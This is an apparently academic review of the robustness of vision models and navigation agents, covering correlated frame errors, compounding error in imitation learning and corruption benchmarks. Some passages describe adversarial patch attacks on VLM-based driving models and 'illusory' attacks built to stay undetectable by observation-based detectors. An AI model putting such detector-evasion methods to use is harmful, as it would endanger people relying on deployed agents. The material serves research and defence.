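| Model | ImageNet-Vid-Robust, anchor | Worst neighbour | YTBB-Robust, anchor | Worst neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67.5% | 52.5% | 57.0% | 43.8% |
| ResNet-152, trained on video frames | 84.8% | 70.2% | 92.9% | 84.7% |
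| EfficientNet-L2 | 88.0% | 82.1% | 67.7% | 63.5% |
| CLIP, without training on the task | 95.3% | 89.2% | 95.2% | 88.5% |

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) attributes CLIP's high scores here to its ability to choose among the test's own category names, whereas most of the other models choose among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. CLIP's gap on ImageNet-Vid-Robust is only 6 points, but its error rate still more than doubles, from 4.7% to 10.8%.

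The results also show that errors on neighbouring frames are strongly correlated. A typical set has 20 neighbours. If ResNet-50 had an independent 32.5% chance of error on each, it would get all 20 right in only 0.04% of sets. It got all 20 right in 52.5% of sets, because its errors were concentrated in certain videos.

### When correlated errors hurt and when they help

Suppose a security camera's software identifies a person in five successive frames and accepts the majority answer, and each frame has a 10% chance of error. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong when three, four or five frames are wrong:

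10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086, or 0.86%.

If a persistent smear causes the same error in all five frames or in none, the majority vote is wrong 10% of the time, the same rate as a single frame.

Correlated errors make the vote less reliable, but they help a robot that must get every decision right. Suppose a robot must make 50 correct decisions in a row, each with a 1% chance of error. If the errors are independent, it succeeds with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%. If the errors always occur together, they all fall in the same 1% of episodes, so it succeeds 99% of the time.

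| How the errors are related | Majority of five wrong (10% error per frame) | All 50 decisions right (1% error each) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.86% | 60.5% |
| Independent in half of cases, identical in the other half | 5.4% | 79.8% |
| Identical | 10% | 99% |
| Worst possible arrangement | 16.7% | 50% |

A given number of errors causes the most wrong votes when they come exactly three at a time, just enough for a majority, and the most failed robot episodes when no two fall in the same episode. Real navigation is less strict than the 50-decision example because an agent can often recover from a wrong turn, though a wrong turn also changes which decisions it faces next.

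Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, measured how many frames in a row errors lasted in simulated driving. They placed an adversarial pattern on a bus shelter or a billboard and sampled 8 to 12 frames, half a second apart, as the car approached. Three driving models recommended the attacker's unsafe action in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames, and the longest run of consecutive errors averaged 6.2 to 7.8 frames, depending on the model and scene. Fernandez and colleagues conclude that requiring three to five frames to agree would not stop the attack.

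Temporal correlation seems to be one reason that errors persist across frames and that voting fails to correct them, but a high error rate can also produce both. With a 75% error rate and independent errors, the longest run of errors in ten frames would still average about five. Majority voting helps only if each vote is more likely to be right than wrong. At this error rate, a majority of five independent frames would be wrong 90% of the time, compared with 75% for a single frame.

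### The independence argument

Ying and colleagues, whose attack adds one fixed pattern to every frame of a route, wrote that a major difference between navigation and tasks such as face recognition is "whether the inputs are independent and identically distributed". Their argument has three premises:

1. Existing methods for finding a universal perturbation treat images as independent draws from one fixed distribution μ. They look for the δ that leaves the fewest answers unchanged, that is, the one that minimises P_{s∼μ}{ f(s + δ) = f(s) }.
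2. Navigation is a Markov decision process. Each state depends on the previous state and action, so the frames of a route are not independent.
3. A method that treats these frames as independent ignores how they are connected, so the perturbation it finds is not the most harmful one.

These premises support the conclusion that attacks on navigation need a different method. They don't show that inputs to face recognition are independent, because the first premise describes only how researchers handle images. In practice, a camera at a border gate may take dozens of frames of the same traveller.

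Video recognition is a counterexample. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* (2018) describes how dependence between frames complicates an attack. The classifier judges short clips, and the right perturbation for a frame depends on its place in the clip, but the attacker can't know in advance where each clip will begin. *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (2026) attacks driving video and criticises earlier work for overlooking how consecutive frames interact. One of the face forgery papers that Ying and colleagues themselves cite as examples of other vision tasks detects forged videos. Video recognition is also a counterexample to the stronger claim by Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, that temporal dependence between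 states is unique to reinforcement learning, the training of agents by reward.

Test cases in navigation can also be independent if each one is a whole episode. When a researcher draws the building, start and goal of every episode at random, the episodes are independent and identically distributed for a given agent and perturbation. The researcher can then calculate a success rate and its margin of error just as for a classifier.

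Treating the frames as separate test cases would be a mistake, however. With n episodes of m frames each and a correlation ρ between errors in the same episode, the frames contain about as much information as

nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent frames. For 100 episodes of 50 frames and ρ = 0.5, that is 196, not 5,000. Fernandez and colleagues used a statistical test that allows for this kind of correlation. Static tests can need a similar correction. When Parlayıcı and colleagues set their face-matching thresholds, for example, each photograph appeared in 499 pairs.

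Some robustness guarantees do not require independent observations. Suppose an agent has no memory, moves exactly as commanded and always chooses its most probable action. Suppose also that no perturbation of size ε or less can change that choice in any frame of its clean route, the route it follows without perturbations. Under such perturbations, the agent still takes the same first action from the same starting position, so it reaches the same second position, and so on to the goal. This holds however strongly the frames or perturbations are correlated. An agent with memory needs a guarantee for the whole sequence of frames, because small disturbances can build up in memory.

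A weaker guarantee also doesn't require independence. If the chance of a changed action is at most 1% at each of 50 steps, the chance that any action changes is at most 50%, the worst case in the table above. But robust accuracy provides neither guarantee because it is an average over images. The average can be high even if some frames of the route aren't covered, and the proof must cover every frame.

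So dependence between frames is not what separates navigation from static tasks. What does separate them is that a static test has a fixed set of inputs. For a classifier f, the expected error under a perturbation δ is

E_{x∼μ}[ ℓ(f(x + δ)) ],

where ℓ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and μ stays the same whatever f and δ are. The corresponding expression for an agent is

E_{s∼d}[ ℓ(π(s + δ)) ], with d = d(π, δ).

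Here d is the distribution of states the agent visits, which depends on both its policy and the perturbation. Ying and colleagues include this dependence in their mathematical model of a disturbed environment, so the model describes the difference more accurately than their sentence about independence does.

The same photographs of a living room can be used to test any classifier with any smudge on the lens. But if a smudge sends a navigation agent into the kitchen, frames recorded on its route without the smudge can't show what it would do there. The researcher therefore has to run the agent again for every perturbation.

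### Exposing false observations

A sequence of frames can reveal a false image that would look normal on its own. When an agent turns 10 degrees to the left, the scene should shift to the right. If its camera has a 90-degree field of view and produces images 256 pixels wide, objects near the centre should move by about 23 pixels. A frame without this shift is suspicious. The agent has an advantage over a passive viewer because it knows which movement it has just made.

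*Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight* (2017) uses one network to predict the current frame from earlier frames and actions. The policy then computes action probabilities for both the predicted and observed frames, and a large difference between the two sets of probabilities signals an attack. The earlier frames may also contain perturbations, but the paper argues that these do little harm to the prediction because the attacker designed them to fool the policy rather than the predictor. An attacker who knows about the predictor could target both. A more recent detector for driving systems, *AD²* (2026), compares images from three cameras with overlapping views at two successive moments.

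General vision-language models are poor at detecting inconsistency over time. In *What's the Catch?*, Hradil and Sánchez Villegas (2026) gave five open models sequences of four to eight images and asked whether something was wrong. When noise replaced one image, the best model was right up to 99.6% of the time. When two neighbouring images were swapped, no model exceeded 57.4%, with chance at 50%. People scored between 75.0% and 91.7% on a subset of the swapped sequences. The models had about 8 billion parameters or fewer, so larger ones may do better, but the experiment shows that a system can receive evidence of tampering without using it.

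Persistent perturbations can also escape a simple check. If the same pattern δ is in every frame, it cancels out when a detector compares neighbouring frames:

(oₜ₊₁ + δ) − (oₜ + δ) = oₜ₊₁ − oₜ.

On a moving robot, a detector that tracks motion could still find the pattern, because the pattern stays in place in the image while the scene moves past. This is harder with a fixed camera, where the background doesn't move either.

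Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, studied attackers who deliberately keep their false observations consistent. They compare the sequences of observations and actions that an agent experiences with and without an attack. If P is the distribution of normal sequences and Q the distribution under attack, the difference is

KL(P‖Q) = E_P[ log P − log Q ].

An attack for which this is zero is called a "perfect illusory attack". No detector that relies on the agent's observations and actions can do better than guessing, however much computing power it has.

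They illustrate this with a world that starts in state A one third of the time and in state B two thirds of the time. The agent must choose an action that suits the state. An attacker who always reports the wrong state reduces the agent's expected reward from 1 to 0, but the agent then observes A in two thirds of episodes, which makes the attack detectable over many episodes. A more careful attacker always reports B when the state is A, but reports A only half the time when the state is B. The agent then observes A in one third of episodes, the same rate as without an attack. Its expected reward falls to 1/6 rather than 0, so this attack does slightly less damage but remains undetectable.

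Franzmeyer and colleagues then tested four simulated control tasks. In one of them, CartPole, the agent moves a cart to balance a pole. Their perfect attack reports the mirror image of the starting position and then simulates how this imaginary cart and pole would respond to the agent's actions. Everything the agent observes obeys the laws of physics, but the agent is responding to the imaginary pole instead of the real one. They set a detector to raise a false alarm in 3% of normal episodes. The table compares the perfect attack with an ordinary one, which changes each observation within a limit but need not keep the sequence consistent.

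| Task | Normal reward | Reward under perfect attack | Perfect attack detected | Ordinary attack detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500.0 | 30.1 | 3.1% | 100% |
| Pendulum | −189.4 | −1,204.8 | 3.0% | 100% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,594.6 | 5.9 | 2.9% | 100% |
| Hopper | 958.1 | 679.2 | 3.1% | 95.6% |

The detector flagged the perfect attacks about as often as normal episodes. These attacks removed almost all of the reward in HalfCheetah but less than a third in Hopper. In a separate test, ten people watched videos of CartPole and Pendulum. They found 32.4% of the videos of a related attack that allows small inconsistencies suspicious, compared with 34.2% of normal videos and more than 80% of videos of ordinary attacks.

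The detector succeeds against ordinary attacks, but it also raises false alarms. If one episode in 1,000 involves an attack, a 3% false alarm rate produces about 30 false alarms for every real attack, and a robot that stops at each alarm would not finish those episodes.

These tasks are much simpler than navigation from images. An observation consists of at most 17 numbers, and the attacker has an accurate simulator of the environment. To deceive a navigation agent in the same way, an attacker would have to generate images of a nonexistent flat, frame by frame, that change correctly whenever the agent turns.

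Sun and colleagues argue that illusory attacks don't scale to images, and use an image generator instead. The generator produces each false frame from the previous four, so the false history continues smoothly. In a driving simulator, the false frames may show the agent safely past a crossing it has not yet reached. This attack lowered an undefended agent's reward from 40.3 to 6.2. Two defences that reconstruct the true image from past frames did not help, with rewards of 4.8 and 6.2.

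It is less clear how consistent these false histories are. Sun and colleagues measured consistency by how much the picture changes between frames, so a frozen picture would score perfectly, even though it should be suspicious when the agent is moving. They also note that a single true frame can expose the false history, for example if the attacker briefly loses control of the camera. A second version of their attack keeps the real scene and removes only the pedestrians, but their sudden disappearance may reveal the attack.

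## How actions change later observations

In *Verify then Steer*, Hou, Qi and colleagues (2026) trace how one ambiguous landmark led to a failed VLN episode. The instruction mentioned a tan couch, then included going through the dining room and waiting outside the house. The agent misjudged which couch the instruction referred to and left the route. It entered rooms that looked much like those on the route and treated them as the dining room. It then moved on to the last part of the instruction, waiting outside, and stopped while still indoors.

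The images in this episode were clean, but a moment of glare on the couch could start the same sequence, and every later error would then happen on a clean image.

An agent can sometimes recover from a misread image. *BeliefNav* (Guo, Huang and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that had to take the third doorway on the left of a hall. When a doorway came into view too early, one version of the agent moved farther and farther from the route. Another version, which kept track of the places where it might have gone wrong, went back to an earlier viewpoint and reached the right bedroom.

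### The states an agent visits

Let dₜ(s) be the probability that the agent is in state s at step t. For an agent without memory, the probabilities at the next step are

dₜ₊₁(s′) = Σₛ dₜ(s) Σₐ π(a | o(s) + δ(s)) P(s′ | s, a),

where o(s) is the clean image in state s and δ(s) is the perturbation there, which is zero if nothing disturbs the image. The average of dₜ over all T steps of an episode is d, the distribution of visited states. Each step's result is the starting point for the next, so a disturbance at one step can change the probabilities at every later step.

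A perturbation can raise an agent's error rate on later, clean images by changing where the agent goes. Suppose that glare affects only the images in a bedroom, where it lowers the agent's chance of choosing the door to the hall from 95% to 70%. If the agent doesn't choose that door, it enters the bathroom. All images in the hall and bathroom are clean, but the agent makes errors on 2% of hall images and 20% of bathroom images, because its training routes rarely included the bathroom. The glare therefore raises its error rate on the first image after the bedroom from 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20% = 2.9% to 0.70 × 2% + 0.30 × 20% = 7.4%.

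### Why the cost can grow with the square of the episode length

The best-known analysis of this effect comes from imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy an expert's actions from recorded routes. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that the performance lost to the policy's errors can grow with the square of the episode length.

Let an episode have T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, such as 1 for every step off the route. J now stands for the expected total cost rather than the expected reward. Let ε be the copy's average error rate in the states that the expert visits, where an error is any action that differs from the expert's. The argument has three steps:

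1. Until its first error, the copy acts exactly like the expert and so visits the same states. The chance that its first error comes at step t is therefore at most εₜ, its error rate in the expert's states at that step.
2. After the error, the copy may be in states that the expert never visited, and ε contains no information about how it behaves there. In the worst case every remaining step costs 1, so the error adds at most T to the total.
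3. Over all the steps, the added cost is at most ε₁T + ε₂T + … + ε_T T. The error rates sum to Tε, which gives

J(copy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

The cost can't exceed the number of steps, T, so *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) bounds it by the smaller of T and T²ε. The paper attributes the quadratic growth to the agent's inability to recover after a mistake. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, note that a problem with only three states can produce this growth, so a better proof could not remove it in general.

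Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, found conditions under which the growth is only linear. They measured ε in the states that the copy itself visits. They also assumed that one wrong action adds at most u to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The limit is then

J(copy) ≤ J(expert) + uTε.

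The limit follows from starting with the expert in control for the whole episode and handing its steps to the copy one at a time, from the beginning. Each handover changes the action at one step, in a state that the copy reaches by itself. The copy's action differs from the expert's with probability εₜ, and a different action adds at most u, so the total over T handovers is at most uTε. If the expert can return to the route within a few steps, u is small. If the wrong action sends the robot down a staircase, u can be as large as T, which makes the limit quadratic in T again.

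The table shows the expected number of wrong or off-route steps for an error rate of 1%. The third column is for an agent that never returns to the route after its first error, and the last is for an agent whose errors each cause at most five such steps.

| Steps T | Separate predictions | Agent that never returns | Quadratic limit, at most T | Linear limit, u = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
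| 50 | 0.5 | 10.9 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 37.2 | 100 | 5 |
| 500 | 5 | 401.7 | 500 | 25 |

Ross and colleagues also showed the problem in two video games. They trained a controller to steer a racing kart by copying a person's laps, but training on more laps did not make it fall off the track less often, because the laps were very similar and showed little about how to recover. In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so the controller trained to copy it often got stuck when it was right up against one. Their remedy, DAgger, runs the trained controller, has the expert give the right action for each state the controller reaches, and retrains on all the data. After 15 rounds, the kart no longer fell off the track.

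In the third test of DAgger, a model read handwritten words letter by letter. The previous predicted letter was only a small part of the next input, so errors compounded less, whereas a navigation agent's turn can change its entire next image. Ordinary training already gave 83.6% accuracy, and DAgger raised it to 85.5%.

### What the limits assume

These results also apply to perturbations if we treat the agent with clean images as the "expert" and the same agent with perturbed images as the "copy". ε is then the share of frames on the clean route in which the perturbation changes the action. If it changes 2% of actions on a 50-step route, the quadratic limit is 50² × 0.02 = 50 steps. This is the entire episode, so the limit is correct but doesn't rule anything out.

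For other reasons too, it is a poor guide to how a particular robot will perform. It covers every possible building, including one where a single wrong turn can't be corrected, while the robot may be in an open room where it can easily turn back. It treats every changed action as an error, although going forward and then turning may work as well as turning first. It also adds up costs at each step, whereas the success rate depends on where the agent stops. For an agent with memory, the state must include the contents of that memory, so two visits to the same spot can count as different states.

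Foster and colleagues later showed that training with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy for giving the expert's action a low probability, can reduce the growth of error with episode length from quadratic to linear for a given number of demonstrations. The result requires a deterministic expert, a policy able to represent that expert, and the same policy at every step. In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, the normalised performance gap between the trained policy and the expert did not grow with episode length. But the theorem covers errors from having too few demonstrations, not errors caused by dirt on the lens after training.

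In theory, errors can grow faster when actions are continuous, such as steering angles. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a smooth, deterministic policy trained to imitate an expert can make errors that grow exponentially with episode length, even when the system itself dampens disturbances. This growth can be avoided if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of states. In simulation, generating actions with a diffusion model, which builds them up from random noise, also helped, as did carrying out several planned actions before observing again. Most of the agents in this comparison choose among a few discrete actions, so the exponential result doesn't apply to them directly.

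### Leaving the route and returning to it

A simple model shows how recovery offsets the accumulation of errors. Suppose an agent is either on or off its route. At each step, it leaves the route with probability e if it is on it, and returns with probability r if it is off it. In the long run, departures and returns balance. If x is the share of time off the route, then (1 − x)e = xr, so

x = e / (e + r).

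The last column of the table adds irreversible events, such as a real robot falling down a staircase or a simulated agent ending the episode with a premature stop action. The agent starts on the route, and each step that begins off the route has a 2% chance of such an event.

| Leaves (e) | Returns (r) | Time off route, without irreversible events | Irreversible failure within 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
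| 0.01 | 0.2 | 4.8% | 8% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 33% | 46% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% | 60% |

Blur might affect both e and r, because the agent needs its images to notice that it is in the wrong place and to find its way back. A test on frames recorded along the correct route can detect a rise in e but not a fall in r, because none of those frames show a place from which the agent would have to return.

Current VLN agents appear to rarely return to the route once they are well off it. *MOON* (2026) ran four models on 600 episodes each, with clean images. In 935 of the 2,400 runs, the agent strayed more than two metres from the route. The study checked 779 of these runs at the agent's first decision at least ten steps later, and in 749 the agent was still more than two metres away. If the chance of returning, r, were the same at every step, it would be about 0.4%. This figure understates the agents' overall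 ability to recover, because the two-metre threshold leaves out small slips that they corrected before straying that far.

An agent's navigation method affects how often it recovers from a deviation. Guo and colleagues counted how often agents returned to the route within five actions of leaving it, where an action is a move to a new waypoint rather than a short step. Their agent returned in 13 of 49 episodes, compared with 4 of 53 for an agent with a simple backtracking rule. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 5 to 32 percentage points. When they also counted episodes in which the agent came within one waypoint of the route, the figures were 25 of 49 and 20 of 53, a difference that could be due to chance.

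### Memory as a carrier

Memory helps an agent follow its route, but it can also prolong a deviation even when every new image is clean. *MOON* tested this by restarting agents from the same position with and without their stored images. Clearing the memory just after a deviation raised the success rate from 13.7% to 28.6%. In episodes without a deviation, clearing it halfway through lowered the success rate from 76.0% to 48.3%.

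One explanation is that images from the wrong rooms mislead the agent. Hou and colleagues support this with an experiment on 100 failed routes. They used the model's attention, the weights it gives to different words when it chooses an action, to estimate which part of the instruction it was following. When they replaced recent off-route images in memory with grey ones, this estimate moved back to an earlier part of the instruction in more than 91% of tests. This suggests that the model had processed views of the wrong rooms as progress through the instruction.

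But removing the misleading images restores little of the agent's ability to recover. In the 779 later states, *MOON* found a success rate of 13.1% with full memory, 16.3% without the images taken after the deviation, and 26.3% with no memory. Full memory therefore lowered the success rate by 13.2 percentage points compared with no memory. Replacing the memory with one from a different building left almost all of that loss, and filling it with visual noise left 7.7 points.

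*MOON* attributes much of the harm to "behavioral inertia", a tendency to keep going without turning. Just after a deviation that followed a forward step, an expert would continue without turning in only 1.9% of cases, while the agents did so in 48.1% with their memory and 10.9% without it. These results are stronger evidence about recovery than the attention experiment, because they measure success and cover four models. Image content may still have an effect, since noise did less harm than real memories.

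Removing a perturbation, for example by cleaning the lens, may not be enough to get the agent back on course. If the perturbed images have already made it deviate, even an accurate memory of the route can make it harder to turn back.

### Changed actions and failed episodes

In *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026) disturbed the memory of four VLN models directly by blurring a share of the remembered images, starting with the oldest, while the models navigated. The table gives the success rates.

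| Model | No blur | 50% blurred | 90% blurred | Relative drop at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorrectNav | 55.97% | 50.00% | 35.82% | 36% |
| DualVLN | 48.51% | 44.03% | 21.64% | 55% |
| AwareVLN | 58.21% | 49.25% | 15.67% | 73% |
| NaVILA | 50.00% | 48.51% | 14.18% | 72% |

The models were fairly robust to blur in half of their memory, perhaps because old images often show places that no longer matter. With 90% blurred, all four succeeded much less often, even though their latest image was still clean. The percentages are consistent with a test of 134 episodes, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. For example, DualVLN succeeded slightly more often with 40% of its memory blurred (50.75%) than with none.

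Makowski and colleagues also measured how much the blur changed individual actions. They moved each model along the correct route regardless of what it predicted, and compared the movements it proposed with and without blur. CorrectNav's proposals changed substantially, yet it kept the most success when it controlled its own movements. AwareVLN's proposals changed less, but it lost the largest share of its success. Makowski and colleagues found no apparent correlation between this sensitivity and success rate, and they conclude that robustness depends mainly on whether a model can recover by using its other inputs.

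Four models are too few to establish that no correlation exists. The sensitivity scores are also hard to compare, because AwareVLN plans one to three steps at a time and CorrectNav three or four. CorrectNav's training could plausibly explain its smaller loss. *CorrectNav* (2025) describes repeatedly finding where the model left the route and training it on corrections from those places. Such training could raise r even if blur still changes many actions. The models differ in other ways too, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of this training.

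A small difference in individual decisions can also accompany a large difference in success. Guo and colleagues compared two ways of choosing waypoints on 1,054 recorded decisions. The simpler method chose the waypoint nearest the goal 29.7% of the time and the full method 31.7%, a difference of 21 decisions. When each method controlled the agent for 100 episodes, the simpler method succeeded in 38% and the full method in 50%.

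Averaging error over frames gives every decision the same weight. If a perturbation changes one action in 50, the per-frame error is 2% whether the agent turns slightly in the middle of a wide room and corrects itself at the next step, or stops in the hall and fails. *AdvNav* (Li and Jiang, 2026) uses the term "soft failures" for perturbations that make wrong actions more likely without changing the route. A measure based on action probabilities counts these cases as damage, but they don't affect the success rate unless a wrong action takes the agent off course.

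## Navigation agents under ordinary image corruption

In theory, the effect of one corrupted image on a navigation agent can range from a single wasted step to failure of the whole episode, so only experiments can show how much damage is usual. The most direct comparison with a static task is still a 2021 study by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, who applied the same seven kinds of corruption to an image classifier and to navigation agents.

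### The same corruptions in two kinds of task

Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained their agents in 60 simulated flats and tested them in 15 others, on 1,100 episodes of PointNav and 1,095 of ObjectNav. An agent could move forward 25 centimetres, turn 30 degrees or stop, and had at most 300 actions per episode. Only the PointNav agents had a position and compass sensor.

Motion blur, defocus blur, speckle noise and spatter came from Hendrycks and Dietterich's collection. Speckle noise is grain that gets stronger in brighter parts of the image, and spatter imitates dirt or drops on the lens. The other three were low light, a cracked lens and a camera with half the usual field of view.

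The classifier was a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. The agents used the same pretrained network, with frozen weights, to process their images, so both kinds of system started from much the same visual features. The table gives the clean scores and the relative drops calculated from the published results. For corruptions with several severity levels, the figure is for the most severe.

| Corruption | ImageNet classifier | PointNav, colour | ObjectNav, colour | ObjectNav, colour and depth |
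|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean score) | 69.8% | 98.8% | 31.1% | 35.6% |
| Cracked lens | −17% | −17% | −77% | −32% |
| Narrow field of view | −35% | −57% | −69% | −72% |
| Low light | −49% | −5% | −65% | −39% |
| Spatter | −72% | −66% | −78% | −41% |
| Motion blur | −86% | −3% | −66% | −43% |
| Defocus blur | −87% | −23% | −84% | −46% |
| Speckle noise | −89% | −32% | −71% | −48% |

Motion blur removed 86% of the classifier's accuracy but only 3% of the PointNav agent's success. For speckle noise the drops were 89% and 32%, and for spatter they were 72% and 66%. Chattopadhyay and colleagues concluded that how hard a corruption is for classifiers may not indicate how hard it is for navigation agents, and that methods for making static systems robust may need changes to work on agents.

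A rank correlation puts a number on the mismatch. It compares the order of the corruptions by classifier accuracy with their order by PointNav success. A value of 1 means that the two orders are the same, −1 that one is the reverse of the other, and 0 that they are unrelated. If dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of corruption i, then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 54) / (7 × 48) ≈ 0.04.

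This correlation is calculated from the published tables, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues did not report it. Seven corruptions are far too few to show that the orders are unrelated. The approximate 95% confidence interval runs from −0.74 to 0.77, so the data are compatible with both strong agreement and strong disagreement. Leaving out the cracked lens changes the correlation to −0.20, and leaving out the narrow field of view changes it to 0.31.

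The individual drops are much more certain. With 1,100 independent episodes, the standard error of a success rate would be at most 1.5 percentage points. The actual error is somewhat larger because the episodes share only 15 flats, but the drop from 86% to 3% under motion blur is still far too large to be due to chance.

### Does the closed loop explain the difference?

A classifier makes one prediction while an agent makes many in a closed loop, but the comparison doesn't isolate this difference, because the two also differ in their images, outputs, other sensors and score floors. Some of the corruptions differed too. ImageNet photographs come from unknown cameras, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues imitated a narrower field of view by cropping the photographs to their centre. The main object is usually near the centre, so cropping probably harms a classifier less than a narrow view harms an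 agent looking for a doorway.

The score floor matters more for some corruptions than for others. In Savva and colleagues' PointNav test, an agent without a camera succeeded in 62% of episodes. That test used different buildings, but if the floor here is also roughly 62%, speckle noise removed 31.4 of the 36.8 percentage points that the camera contributed, or 85%, which is close to the classifier's 89%. Motion blur removed only 8% of the camera's contribution, so a different floor does not explain its small effect.

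With spatter on its images, the PointNav agent succeeded in only 33.6% of episodes, well below 62%. This suggests that spatter did more than hide information. The agent probably still relied on its images and acted on false obstacles or openings, when it would have done better to ignore the camera and head for the goal's coordinates. Confirming this would require testing an agent trained without a camera in the same flats.

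Motion blur reduced the ObjectNav agent's success by 66% and the PointNav agent's by 3%, although both act in a closed loop. The most important difference between them is probably the PointNav agent's position sensor. PointNav agents use their images mainly to get round obstacles, and the outline of a wall probably survives motion blur better than the details of an alarm clock or a mug that an ObjectNav agent has to find.

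The last column of the table supports this explanation. The ObjectNav agent had a clean depth camera to help it get around, so it probably needed its colour images mostly for recognition, which is also the classifier's job. Excluding the narrow field of view, the six corruptions harmed this agent in the same order as the classifier. Two random orders of six items match once in 720 times, though a chance match is more likely when several columns are compared. In averages over three further test runs, only defocus blur and speckle noise changed places, and their scores were almost equal.

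Differences in the images don't seem to be the main explanation. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also tested an object detector trained on similar simulated rooms. Its average precision, a score that combines finding objects with locating them accurately, fell by 87% under spatter and 90% in low light. In PointNav, spatter was still very harmful, but low light reduced performance by only 5%. The performance of the ObjectNav agent with a colour camera fell by 78% under spatter and 65% in low light, much closer to the detector's results.

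If the position sensor protects PointNav agents, removing it should make them more vulnerable. Results for Occupancy Anticipation, which won the 2020 Habitat Challenge navigation competition, are consistent with this. The agent builds a map as it moves. With ideal sensors, including depth, it succeeded in 92.5% of episodes on clean images and 94.8% with spatter on the colour images. The competition removed the position sensor and added noise to the agent's movements and cameras. Under these conditions, replacing the usual image noise with spatter lowered success from 65.9% to 41.6%. The agent had to estimate its own movement from successive images, so spatter could make it lose track of where it was. However, the two tests used different trained versions of the agent.

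*The Surprising Effectiveness of Visual Odometry Techniques for Embodied PointGoal Navigation* (Zhao, 2021) reports that agents that succeed in 99.6% of episodes in ideal conditions succeed in only 0.3% with realistic noise and no position sensor. Visual odometry, which estimates movement by comparing images, raised the best success rate on the realistic test from 64.5% to 71.7%.

Agents that rely on visual odometry differ in their sensitivity to corruption, and, as with face recognition, a high score on clean images does not guarantee robustness. In *Robustness of Embodied Point Navigation Agents*, Rajič (2022) tested two entrants from the 2021 Habitat Challenge in 42 combinations of image corruption and noisy movement. UCU MLab had succeeded in 95% of episodes on the competition's leaderboard and VO2021 in 81% (AI Habitat, 2021). But VO2021 performed reasonably well under low light, both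 kinds of blur and speckle noise, while UCU MLab failed under moderate and severe speckle noise. Rajič attributes this to VO2021's odometry, which its developers had designed to be robust.

Changes in colour, random shifts of the image and a narrower field of view made both agents fail. Shifts may be especially harmful to visual odometry because they resemble the effect of a turn. They would probably affect a classifier much less, because moving an object a few pixels does not change its correct label.

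These results suggest that the effect of a corruption depends heavily on what the agent needs its images for. They don't show how much the closed loop adds to that effect. To measure that, researchers would have to test the same agent with the same corruptions both while it controls its own movements and on recorded frames, then compare its errors.

### Collisions, long routes and failed stops

Chattopadhyay and colleagues also found that, under defocus blur and speckle noise, agents with a colour camera collided more often and stayed farther from the goal even at their closest point in the episode. Adding a fault in the agent's movements, such as drifting sideways on each forward step, increased collisions further.

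Longer routes made the failures more common. The table gives success rates for PointNav with a colour camera, averaged over three test runs.

| Shortest route | Clean | Low light | Cracked lens | Spatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2.28 m | 99.6% | 99.4% | 94.1% | 74.9% |
| 2.29 to 4.39 m | 99.4% | 95.5% | 80.1% | 18.7% |
| 4.40 to 9.61 m | 97.9% | 85.3% | 70.5% | 10.2% |

Route length made almost no difference to the failure rate on clean images, but in low light the rate rose from 0.6% on the shortest routes to 14.7% on the longest. This is what one would expect if errors build up, but it doesn't show how they build up. Longer routes also pass more furniture and include more turns, so each step may be harder. Between the middle and longest groups of routes, failures increased less than in proportion to route length with a cracked lens, and more than in proportion in low light.

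Spatter was unusual because it did almost as much damage at medium severity as at the highest. It lowered PointNav success to 38.4% at the third of five severity levels and to 34.6% at the fifth. With speckle noise, success was 89.2% and 66.7% at those levels. Testing at only one severity could therefore greatly overstate or understate the difference between two corruptions.

Stopping errors were a major source of failure in ObjectNav. Agents stopped when the goal object was out of range, or failed to stop when it was in range and in view. Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested a perfect stopping rule, which ended the episode as soon as the goal was in range. It raised success from 31.1% to 38.2% on clean images (7.1 percentage points), and from 4.6% to 18.5% with defocus blur and sideways drift together (13.9 points).

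The two disturbances lowered success by 85% when the agent decided for itself when to stop, and by 52% with perfect stopping. Even with perfect stopping, the agent often never reached the object. Passing an object without noticing it also counts as success under this rule, so the results somewhat overstate how well the agent searched. In PointNav, stopping was rarely a problem because the agent can use its position sensor to determine when it has arrived.

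*SpikingNav* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent agent that did better on the same ObjectNav test. The agent uses a spiking neural network, in which each unit adds up its inputs over time and sends a signal only when the total crosses a threshold. This is meant to keep brief disturbances that are too weak to cross the threshold from having much effect on the agent's memory. Its average success rate under corruption was 13.7%, compared with 8.5% for an ordinary network, and it also did slightly better on clean images. Under corruption it kept 40% of its clean success rate, while the ordinary network kept 27%.

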